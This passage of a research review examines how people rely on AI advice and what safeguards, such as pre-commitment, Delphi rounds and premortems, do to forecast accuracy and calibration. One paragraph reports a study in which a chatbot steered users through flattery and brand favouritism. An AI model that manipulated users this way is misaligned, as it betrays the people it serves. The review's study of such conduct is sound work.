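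People who started alone misclassified 7% of that type of sample. Once they received AI recommendations, their error rate on it rose to 37%, the same as for people who had used the AI from the start, so practising alone gave no detectable protection. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many followed it anyway.

These participants never recorded their own answer for a sample before seeing the AI's recommendation for it, so the experiment did not strictly test pre-commitment. It is more relevant to a firm that lets new employees forecast alone for a few months and then gives them an AI advisor. On this evidence, a period of unaided work does not replace recording a judgment on each decision.

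After the researchers switched off the AI, people who had begun with it still misclassified 33% of the samples that it had got wrong. They also put an average of 3.72 of five ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, in the category that the AI's bias favoured, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet used the AI. A manager who has consulted the same model for two years may therefore write down a "first" forecast that already contains some of the model's errors. The benefit of combining independent forecasts would then shrink over time, even if everyone followed the rule.

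### Doctors with a mostly accurate AI

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose what the AI would get wrong. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, instead reports a randomised trial of a customised version of GPT-4 with no planted errors. In the trial, 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

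The 43 human-first doctors wrote down their diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps, using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google. Next, they pasted the case and their answers into the AI model, which gave its own assessment and compared it with theirs. They then kept or revised their answers. The 27 AI-first doctors could use the model from the beginning. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had written them.

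The human-first doctors averaged 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterwards. The AI-first doctors averaged 85%. The 3-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first). The researchers had planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point gap, so the trial can't rule out a smaller but useful advantage for AI-first.

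AI-first doctors scored 8.9% better (interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most directly. This is the best evidence that pre-commitment can worsen professionals' decisions, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. Everett and colleagues also appear to have compared cases with a simple t-test, which tends to overstate certainty because each doctor contributed several cases.

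If the difference is real, one explanation is that the human-first doctors anchored on their own early answers. But they still often changed those answers after seeing the AI's assessment. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Even the 14 human-first doctors who sent the model only the required text all changed something in their answers.

The other explanation is that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. They later compared 29 cases where the AI had received the doctor's answers with 29 matched cases where it had not. Its list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases with the answers and 3% without them. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

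The human-first doctors therefore seem to have received a less independent second opinion than the AI-first doctors did. The trial changed two things at once, the order and the information the AI had, so its results can't show which of them mattered. For a firm the remedy is simple. The manager keeps her 40,000 out of the first request, and once she has the AI's own forecast on record, she can show it hers and ask for criticism. An instruction to ignore her number is not enough, since the model in this trial had a similar instruction. (Newer models may follow it better, but a manager has no need to rely on that.)

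In both the AI-first and human-first groups, at least 96% of doctors agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues did not compare doctors' confidence with their accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the increase was justified.

### Other forcing steps that did not help

Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results, and some of the failures involved decisions closer to professional work than judging meals. In 2023, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that nobody had explored how such steps would affect psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) have since tested them in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition*. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence with biased AI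 recommendations, and none of the three forcing steps reduced the effect of the bias. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, a personality trait describing how willing someone is to think hard when nobody requires it.

Changing the form of the advice may work better in such cases. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged features of the situation, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions. A firm could similarly have the AI list what is likely to raise or lower grinder sales before it gives a number, although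 a forecast without a number is of limited use for placing an order.

In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on AI-written plans, the question about hidden assumptions did best, but the evidence for it is weaker than that result suggests. The only significant difference in overreliance was between people who answered it and people who answered the what-if question. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no extra question. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct assessment were about 55% lower with the assumptions question than with no extra question. The two analyses conflict, so it is hard to say that the question helped until someone repeats the experiment.

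Ghosh and colleagues' participants had also read and rated the AI's plan before they reached the question, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. Without a safeguard, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. With five groups of only about 30 people each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but there was no sign that the extra writing helped.

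Forcing steps may do harm. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to language models, cites work in which such steps made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who stop paying attention because they get too many alerts.

### Why the results differ

Much of the explanation is how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the person. Suppose a pre-commitment rule leads the manager to stick with her own view in five more launch-or-cancel decisions where she and the AI disagree. If the AI is wrong in four of the five, she gets four right and one wrong, instead of one right and four wrong. If the AI is right in four, the result is the reverse. Agudo and colleagues' main results come from cases where the AI was always wrong, so sticking with one's own view could only help. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, against 75% for doctors without it, so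 doctors who gave it more influence would usually have done better.

The AI's overall accuracy can be misleading. The manager may agree with it on all the easy products, and its accuracy on those is no guide to whether to believe it on the grinder. The manager needs to know how often the AI has been right when the two disagreed, and a firm can't know that unless its employees write down their own judgments first. That is a good reason to collect first forecasts for a while, even where the AI seems to be better.

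Recording a judgment first is more useful when the person is usually right, so experienced staff have more reason to do it. But ability alone did not stop people from following wrong advice. Vicente and Matute's participants got 93% of the critical samples right on their own and only 63% right with the AI. In the emergency experiment, biased recommendations influenced clinicians as well as non-experts. Neither Vicente and Matute's participants nor the clinicians had special information that the AI lacked. The manager who knows that a retailer has cut her shelf space has a specific reason to disagree with the AI. That might protect her better than general skill, though none of these experiments tested it.

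The effort a step demands and the person's willingness to make it also matter. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing steps were more helpful to people with a high need for cognition, which fits the psychiatric result. If this holds in firms, the employees who most need the safeguard may benefit least from it. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, Buçinca's participants also disliked the steps. The article quotes a researcher named Riva, who expects professionals in fields such as health care and law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems.

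Milder steps may be enough for some tasks. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that people relied less on incorrect suggestions when the AI gave only part of its explanation, in two studies on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which uses a tissue-sample task like Vicente and Matute's, reports that people took on less of an AI's bias after a message stressing the risk of mistakes. These steps take less time than a written forecast, but they leave the firm with no record of what employees thought on their own.

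Recording a judgment first need not add much time if the employee has to study the decision anyway. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors from the judge-first group who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to about a minute and a half and became significant. A manager with one factory order to place can easily spare that time, but one who approves fifty small reorders a day may start entering any number just to see the AI's answer.

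## Discussing the decision with colleagues before consulting the AI

Pre-commitment preserves the manager's own judgment, but it can't supply facts she doesn't have. Her colleagues may have them, as the sales lead and the supply manager do in the grinder example. The AI advisor won't have these facts unless someone types them in, so talking to colleagues first can improve both the manager's forecast and her question to the AI.

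Colleagues also disagree with her, so she learns that the evidence supports more than one forecast and that her range may be too narrow. If she has to explain her forecast of 40,000 to people who know the market, she may notice that she based most of it on the sales of one earlier grinder.

Groups do not reliably outperform individuals, however. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes older experiments in which groups outperformed even their best member, and others in which working together made the result worse.

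### How a discussion can go wrong

One risk is herding, where people follow whoever spoke first. If three colleagues have already forecast about 60,000, the fourth may assume they know something she doesn't and keep her 40,000 to herself. That may be reasonable for her, but the others never hear about the shelf space. Deference to seniority has a similar effect. Once the head of the division has called the grinder a sure success, a junior analyst takes a personal risk by forecasting 30,000.

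Groups can also put agreement ahead of scrutiny, which psychologists call groupthink. *Better Together?* (2024) describes a small group of volunteers from a civil society organisation who debated whether to deploy an AI system. Three switched from no to yes after reading explanations of how the system worked. The transcript suggests that one switched for the sake of harmony and that another then followed. This was a single group, so it can't show how common the problem is.

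Shared optimism is harder to fix, because nobody is withholding doubts. A team that has spent a year on the grinder may sincerely believe in it, and each member will leave the meeting with a few more reasons to believe in it. Asking someone outside the team or doing a worst-case review is more likely to help than asking another member.

### Private estimates before and after the discussion

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. To deal with herding and deference, the method has each person first write down an estimate privately. A coordinator then circulates the estimates and the reasons for them without names, and everyone revises in private. The coordinator may repeat this for another round or two before combining the final estimates, usually by taking the median or mean.

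For the grinder, one round might look like this. (The numbers are again fictional.)

| | First estimate | Reason shared with the others | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 40,000 | Last grinder sold 38,000; retailer cut shelf space | 45,000 |
| Sales lead | 52,000 | Retailer plans to restore the space in spring | 50,000 |
| Supply manager | 36,000 | Competitor has a similar grinder on the way | 41,000 |
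| Finance analyst | 44,000 | Home coffee sales are rising | 44,000 |
| Average | 43,000 | | 45,000 |

The private revision matters because a manager might be as reluctant to give way to a colleague in a meeting as Almog's freelancers were to change their answers when a recruiter could see them do it. Anonymity is hard to keep in a team of four, since everyone will guess who knows about the retailer's plans. But a company can still keep the estimates private until everyone has submitted one, and ask the most senior person to comment last.

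The manager consults the AI only after this discussion. As with her own forecast, she should leave the team's 45,000 out of the first request, but she should include facts from the discussion, such as the retailer's plans. Sharing these facts also has a drawback, because if the retailer changes its mind, the team and the AI will be wrong in the same direction. That risk is usually worth accepting, since an AI forecast that ignores the shelf space would be less accurate to begin with.

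### How much four opinions are worth

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out, and they cancel less when people make the same errors. Suppose that n people make estimates, that each person's error has the same variance, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r times the variance. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the error of the average:

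variance of the average = variance × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If each of four people has a standard error of 20%, a correlation of 0.2 gives

20% × √((1 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 4) = 20% × √0.4 ≈ 12.6%

The table shows how the result changes with the correlation. Its last column is the number of fully independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average | Equivalent number of independent people |
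|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 18.4% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1 |

These correlations are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own from past forecasts. But they show why colleagues who have all asked the same model add little. If all four start from the AI's 60,000 and adjust it slightly, their errors will be closely correlated, and their average will be barely more accurate than one person's estimate. Adding people doesn't solve this, because with a correlation of 0.8, the average of a hundred estimates would still have a standard error of about 17.9%, well above that of four estimates with a correlation of 0.2.

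By the same arithmetic, a group can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Four people who all arrive at about 60,000 will see this as strong confirmation. If they treat their estimates as independent, they will assume a standard error of 10% and give a 90% range of about 16% either side of their forecast. If the correlation is really 0.8, the range should be about 30% either side. Assuming normally distributed errors, the range they gave will contain actual sales only about 63% of the time.

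Asking several AI models may have similar limits. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AIs in three tasks. Small panels made people more accurate than a single AI did, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. One possible reason the larger panels did not help is that the AIs' errors were correlated.

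Discussion raises the correlation between colleagues' errors, because people who have heard the same reasons move closer together. It helps only if it also improves each person's estimate enough to compensate. If the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5, each person's standard error has to fall from 20% to below 16% before the group's average improves. When one colleague has an important fact that the others lack, it could easily fall that far. When everyone has read the same report, it probably won't, and the company would do better to average the private estimates and skip the meeting. A company that keeps the estimates from before and after discussion can check which set was closer to actual sales.

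The formula also assumes that the group as a whole is not biased. If all four people tend to forecast 10% too high, their average will also tend to be 10% too high, even if they work independently.

### Groups that discuss the AI's answer

Chiang and colleagues tested what happens when a group sees the AI's answer before its members start talking. They recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. 93 people worked alone, and the rest worked in 92 groups of two or three, which had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool.

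| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether its advice was good or bad, and because the AI was right only slightly more than half the time, the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out. The groups' greater willingness to follow the AI would have been an advantage if it had been more accurate. The accuracy gap between Black and white defendants was 1.8 points for groups and 14 for individuals.

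In the chat logs, some groups opened the discussion with the AI's prediction and others used it to settle disagreements, which may explain why groups followed the AI more. One participant wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". A rule that requires consensus therefore gives the AI extra influence when colleagues have a real disagreement to work through. Taking the median of private estimates avoids this because nobody has to change their estimate.

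In an exploratory analysis, groups whose members weighed the defendants' details differently followed the AI less but were no more accurate.

The evidence on confidence is more limited. Participants rated their confidence in each final decision from 1 to 5. When they correctly overruled the AI, groups averaged 4.09 and individuals 3.81, a significant difference. Chiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better calibration, because people should be confident when they are right. In all other cases, including when they followed wrong advice, groups were about as confident as individuals, but groups followed wrong advice more often. The experiment measured confidence only after the final decision, so it can't show whether discussion made people more confident.

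### Before or after the AI

In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the AI's prediction first, so it shows the risks of AI-first discussion but not whether discussing first is better. *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. In that study, 46 master's students, some working alone and others in teams of four, solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them.

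Every student first answered privately. Group-first teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the AI's answer and had another minute to decide. AI-first teams saw the AI's answer before any discussion and had two minutes to talk about it.

| | Private answers combined | After discussion without AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-first teams | 50% | 58% | 75% |
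| AI-first teams | 58% | – | 79% |

Both kinds of team did better than students who worked alone with the AI, who finished at 69%. AI-first teams finished 4 points ahead of group-first teams, but they had started 8 points ahead, so the group-first teams improved slightly more. Natali and colleagues suspect that group-first teams became attached to their agreed answer and dismissed the AI. Those teams followed the AI's mistakes less often, but they also rejected more of its right answers. However, they had only half as long to consider its advice, and that alone may explain the difference.

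The experiment is also far too small to settle the question. The paper reports six teams, though its statistics fit seven, four group-first and three AI-first. With so few teams, one strong puzzle-solver could account for the difference.

Other experiments on timing tend to favour early advice. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments on team decisions. In the first, teams made better predictions when they received an algorithm's advice earlier, because they were more willing to adopt it. But the paper also reports that early advice reduced teams' efforts to make sense of the problem together. Thinking less does little harm to the immediate prediction if the algorithm is accurate, but it does more harm when conditions change and nobody on the team understands what drives the result.

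*It Depends on the Timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023) reports that teams working on a new product did better when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second. *Chatbot Catalysts* (Gurkan and Yan, 2023) reports that early help led teams to share a wider range of information and combine it better. But the chatbot supplied facts the teams needed, not a forecast that might have been wrong. It makes sense to get facts early, whoever has them, and in the grinder example the colleagues have the most important ones.

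No usable study cleanly separates the effect of discussing a decision before consulting an AI from the effect of discussing it afterwards. The case for talking first is that independent errors tend to partly cancel when judgments are combined, and it also draws on how groups behaved when they saw the AI's answer first. The experiments on timing favor consulting the AI first, at least when its advice is good. A company could reasonably have staff make private estimates and briefly exchange reasons before seeing the AI's answer, then discuss the decision again afterwards, as long as it leaves enough time for the second discussion.

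### An AI that argues the other side

If a group discusses the AI's answer, someone can play devil's advocate and argue against it. People who do this are often less persuasive because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about how colleagues will see them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues therefore gave the role to GPT-3.5 in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024).

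In one experiment, 350 people in 120 groups made the same kind of predictions about defendants. Each person predicted privately, saw a different AI model's prediction, discussed the case with the group and could then revise their own prediction. The majority decided the group's answer. This is close to the Delphi sequence, except that the AI's answer came before the discussion. Some groups had a devil's advocate that argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority, and it either asked a few questions at the start or replied throughout the chat. The other groups had no devil's advocate.

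Only the version of the devil's advocate that replied throughout and argued against the AI made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). This is weak evidence because the researchers compared four versions with the control group, apparently without adjusting for multiple comparisons. Four independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance nearly one time in five. The devil's advocate was mainly meant to make groups follow wrong advice less often, but no version did so significantly.

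People in the most accurate groups, which had a devil's advocate, rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than people in groups without one did. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument made the discussion unpleasant. If so, a company that judges its discussions by participants' satisfaction may drop the kind that leads to the most accurate decisions.

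A devil's advocate might be more useful for countering deference to seniority. Junior participants in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated when an AI also objected, and one said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw little point in the extra effort if the group was going to reach the same decision anyway. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a version in which a person in the minority privately sends an objection to the AI, which raises it in the group chat without saying who sent it. This protects the junior analyst, but it also keeps colleagues from knowing when a warning about the retailer comes from the person who speaks to the retailer every week, which should give it more weight.

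### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Almost all of these participants were students or online recruits. The best evidence from inside a company comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), which reports a 2024 field experiment with 776 employees of the consumer goods firm Procter & Gamble. The employees spent a one-day virtual workshop developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the ideas without knowing who had worked in pairs or used the tool.

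Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Working with a colleague therefore raised average scores for people without AI but made almost no difference for people with it. But about 15% of the ideas from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% for people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI did not do significantly better than that group on this measure.

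Part of the AI's benefit may have come from an hour of training in using it for such tasks, which the other employees received only after submitting their ideas. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School, which helped fund the research, and several of the paper's authors work for the company.

The experiment measured the quality of product ideas, not overconfidence, though it did ask people whether they expected their idea to rank in the top 10%. Those with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to say yes, even though their ideas were better. This is some evidence against the view that AI always makes people overconfident, but a single yes-or-no question about rank can't show whether a manager's sales range is too narrow. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also did not vary whether pairs talked before or after they used the AI.

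A company should be careful about using these results to justify replacing peer discussion with an AI. People can come up with a good idea without knowing the retailer's plans, but they may need to know those plans to forecast sales. Ideas developed with AI were also more similar to one another than those developed without it. If the same is true of forecasts made with the same model, many of the company's forecasts will share the same mistakes.

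## Working through the worst case before consulting the AI

A worst-case review makes colleagues ask how the coffee grinder launch could fail, which they may not do even after a good discussion if they are all optimistic about it. The reason to hold the review before the AI answers is that people who have just read a page of reasons why the grinder will sell 60,000 units will probably find it harder to think of reasons why it won't. This is an inference from research on anchoring, since the main experiments on worst-case reviews did not vary the order.

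### Four procedures

In the best-known procedure, the premortem, people ask what did go wrong with the project instead of what might (Klein 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). The leader makes sure everyone knows the plan, then announces that it was a disaster. Each person independently writes down reasons for the failure. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, the team members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. *The Pre-Mortem*, a National Weather Service handout based on an earlier book by Klein, has the leader look into a crystal ball and see a failure so bad that the team members are no longer speaking to each other. It allows about an hour.

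The manager can go first, despite the advice that the most senior person should speak last, because everyone has already written a list by then. A junior analyst may also find it easier to criticise the plan after her boss has done so.

Three other procedures have a similar purpose. The table shows the steps of all four, with an example of what the manager might write if her team expects to sell 45,000 grinders. (The numbers are fictional.)

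| Procedure | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Assume the plan has failed; list causes alone; share them; revise the plan | "We sold 20,000 because the retailer never restored our shelf space" |
| Worst-case scenario | Describe the worst plausible outcome; work out its causes and cost; prepare for it | "We might sell 15,000 and have 30,000 left in the warehouse" |
| Consider the opposite | State a conclusion; list reasons it could be wrong; revise it or one's confidence in it | "Home coffee sales may be rising because of capsules, which don't need a grinder" |
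| Low, middle and high | Estimate three outcomes; give each a probability, adding up to 100%; then forecast | "25,000 (20%), 45,000 (60%), 60,000 (20%)" |

Considering the opposite works in either direction, so a manager who wants to cancel the grinder can use it to look for reasons to launch. A premortem or a worst-case scenario covers only what could go wrong. The three estimates cover both directions but don't require the manager to give reasons.

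Suppose the team does a premortem on an order of 45,000 grinders. The sales lead writes that the retailer changed its mind about the shelf space. The supply manager writes that a competitor launched a cheaper grinder in March, and the finance analyst writes that a faulty motor led to bad reviews in the first month. The team's manager can act on all three before Friday by asking the retailer to confirm the space in writing, ordering 30,000 with an option on 15,000 more, and having an engineer test the motor.

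The premortem can also change her forecast. Suppose her 45,000 assumed that the retailer would restore the space, and she now sees a 20% chance that it won't, in which case she expects to sell about 28,000. Her average forecast becomes

0.8 × 45,000 + 0.2 × 28,000 = 41,600

which is only slightly lower. The bottom of her 90% range has to fall further, to somewhere below 28,000, because she can't leave an outcome with a 20% chance outside it.

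### Listing reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), one of the oldest studies of such exercises, provides some of the best evidence that they improve judgment. Volunteers answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated the probability that they were right. The 68 people in the analysis first answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they listed every reason they could find for and against each option before choosing.

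Without the lists, they were right 62.9% of the time and their average stated probability was 72.0%, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. With the lists, they were right 66.9% of the time and their average stated probability was 69.7%, which cut overconfidence to 2.8 points. Calibration also improved significantly, but the 4-point rise in accuracy was not statistically significant.

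A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Participants chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then stated their confidence. Writing a reason in favour of their answer made no difference, probably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it reduced calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probability and the share of right answers, from 0.015 to 0.009.

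People who wrote one reason for and one against did not improve significantly, which surprised the researchers. But their calibration error fell from 0.012 to 0.006, the same drop as in the group that wrote only a reason against, so the experiment is poor evidence that asking for both is worse. However, a further 44 people who wrote one reason for each option before choosing didn't improve either. Koriat and colleagues advise people to put their extra effort into finding contrary reasons.

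People found it difficult to write a reason against their own answer. Of the 66 who had to, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of it. A company that puts a "reasons against" box on its forecast form should expect some employees to fill it with reasons that support their forecast.

A general request to be objective is a poor substitute for working through the worst case. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first examined how people treat new evidence on social issues, and the second examined how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Neither measured forecast accuracy or calibration. Still, the result fits Skitka's finding that telling people to check an automated aid did not stop them from following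 its mistakes.

### What premortems change

Klein's article cites only one study for the premortem, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), and credits the method with a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". Collins points out that the study actually found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the study measured neither accuracy nor calibration.

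Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so we can't tell when, if ever, the students were too confident. A company that tracks confidence should at least record it again after the team revises its plan.

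Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, report similar results from 53 students who assessed a university's plan to have everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence more than imagining it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no significant difference, but an experiment that small would detect only a large effect. Both experiments measured confidence and understanding, not accuracy.

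*Problems with Premortems*, a poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), reports three studies and a pilot in which 2,345 people made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. People who did a premortem became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined a good result, but they were no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing research or updating their prediction. They also put more of the blame for their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as weather and bad luck.

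The grinder team could make the same mistake by writing only "demand was weak". It might help to require each reason to name something the team can check or change before placing the order, though this is only a suggestion.

The evidence is more encouraging in research on plans and performance. In *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis by Peabody (2017), 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises with little time, using a premortem in half of them and a standard military review of the plan in the other half. When teams used the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less fixated on their plan and took no longer. Few studies of premortems have come this close to measuring decision quality.

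Peabody also compared premortems with the worst-case scenario method. Among 72 people assessing their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but among 82 people assessing a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both comparisons, the methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a company with an expensive decision to make might want to use both. Neither comparison measured accuracy or calibration.

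Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) tested the participants most like a company's staff, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. As Collins describes the experiment, teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible and suggested better changes to the plan. The premortem teams also found more of the serious risks that the people running the real project had missed. This is good evidence that premortems help professionals find risks, but it doesn't show that premortems improve their sales forecasts.

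A team can also take the exercise too far. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that participants trying to remove every risk may water down the plan or drag out the process, and that a plan with very little risk may have little upside. They also kept no written record because they worried about leaks. A company that does the same cannot check later whether its premortems identified the right risks.

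### When lower confidence helps and when it harms

The Brier score shows whether lower confidence has made someone's probabilities better or worse. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the manager gives a launch an 80% chance of breaking even and it does, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, her score is 0.8² = 0.64.

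Suppose she predicts that each of many launches will break even, is right with probability p, and always states probability q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on how often she is right. The second is a penalty for bad calibration and is zero when her stated probability matches how often she is right. If a premortem lowers her confidence without changing her predictions, it can affect only the second term.

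| How often she is right | Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.13 |
| 85% | 60% | 0.19 |

A manager who is right 60% of the time scores better if she lowers her stated confidence from 80% to 60%. But a manager who is right 85% of the time and states 85% confidence scores worse if she drops to 60% after a premortem. A company that measured only confidence would count both drops as successes.

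Koriat and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which improved from 0.246 to 0.209 when people listed reasons. A little under half of this improvement came from better calibration. The rest came from people getting more answers right and being better at telling which of their answers were right, although neither change was statistically significant by itself.

Caution alone can still help people who are very overconfident. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Some then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time but stated cautious probabilities. When they later worked without it, their calibration error fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, while their accuracy rose no more than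 in the other groups. Calibration did not improve in the groups that saw the same AI's predictions with probabilities that matched its accuracy or with no probabilities.

### How wrong firms' sales forecasts are

Lowering managers' confidence should usually help if most of them are overconfident, and the best evidence on sales forecasts suggests that they are. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 US firms between 2019 and 2024. Each firm forecast the revenue that the same payments company would process for it over the next three months, so the researchers could check the forecasts against actual transactions. In most rounds, firms received a reward if their forecast was within 10% of actual revenue.

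Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of actual revenue. Firms would have done slightly better by repeating their last quarter's revenue. The average forecast was about 16% too high, and actual revenue fell outside the range between a firm's lowest and highest estimates 39% of the time. In one round, the researchers asked firms how likely they were to come within 10%. The average answer was about 63%, more than three times their success rate. If every firm had said 63% and 18% had succeeded, their average Brier score would have been about 0.35, compared with 0.15 if they had all said 18%.

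These firms were much smaller than the kitchenware company. The median firm had two employees, and the owner usually made the forecast. Larger firms in the sample made more accurate forecasts but were no less optimistic on average. None of the experiments involved an AI advisor.

Bloom and colleagues tried four ways to improve the forecasts, each on a random selection of firms. Some firms first looked up their recent revenue on the payments company's dashboard. Some could earn up to $400 for an accurate forecast. Some practised on up to ten imaginary businesses, and some estimated a range of outcomes, from lowest to highest, before making their main forecast. The table shows the change in percentage points.

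| Treatment | Forecasts within 10% | Actual revenue outside the firm's range |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up recent revenue | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Each extra $100 of reward | +0.9 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Practice forecasts | −1.4 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Range of outcomes first | −0.6 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |

Looking up recent revenue added about 45 seconds to the survey and did more for accuracy than thinking about extreme outcomes. The benefit did not carry over to the next survey, which is a reason to require the lookup in the forecast form rather than rely on habit.

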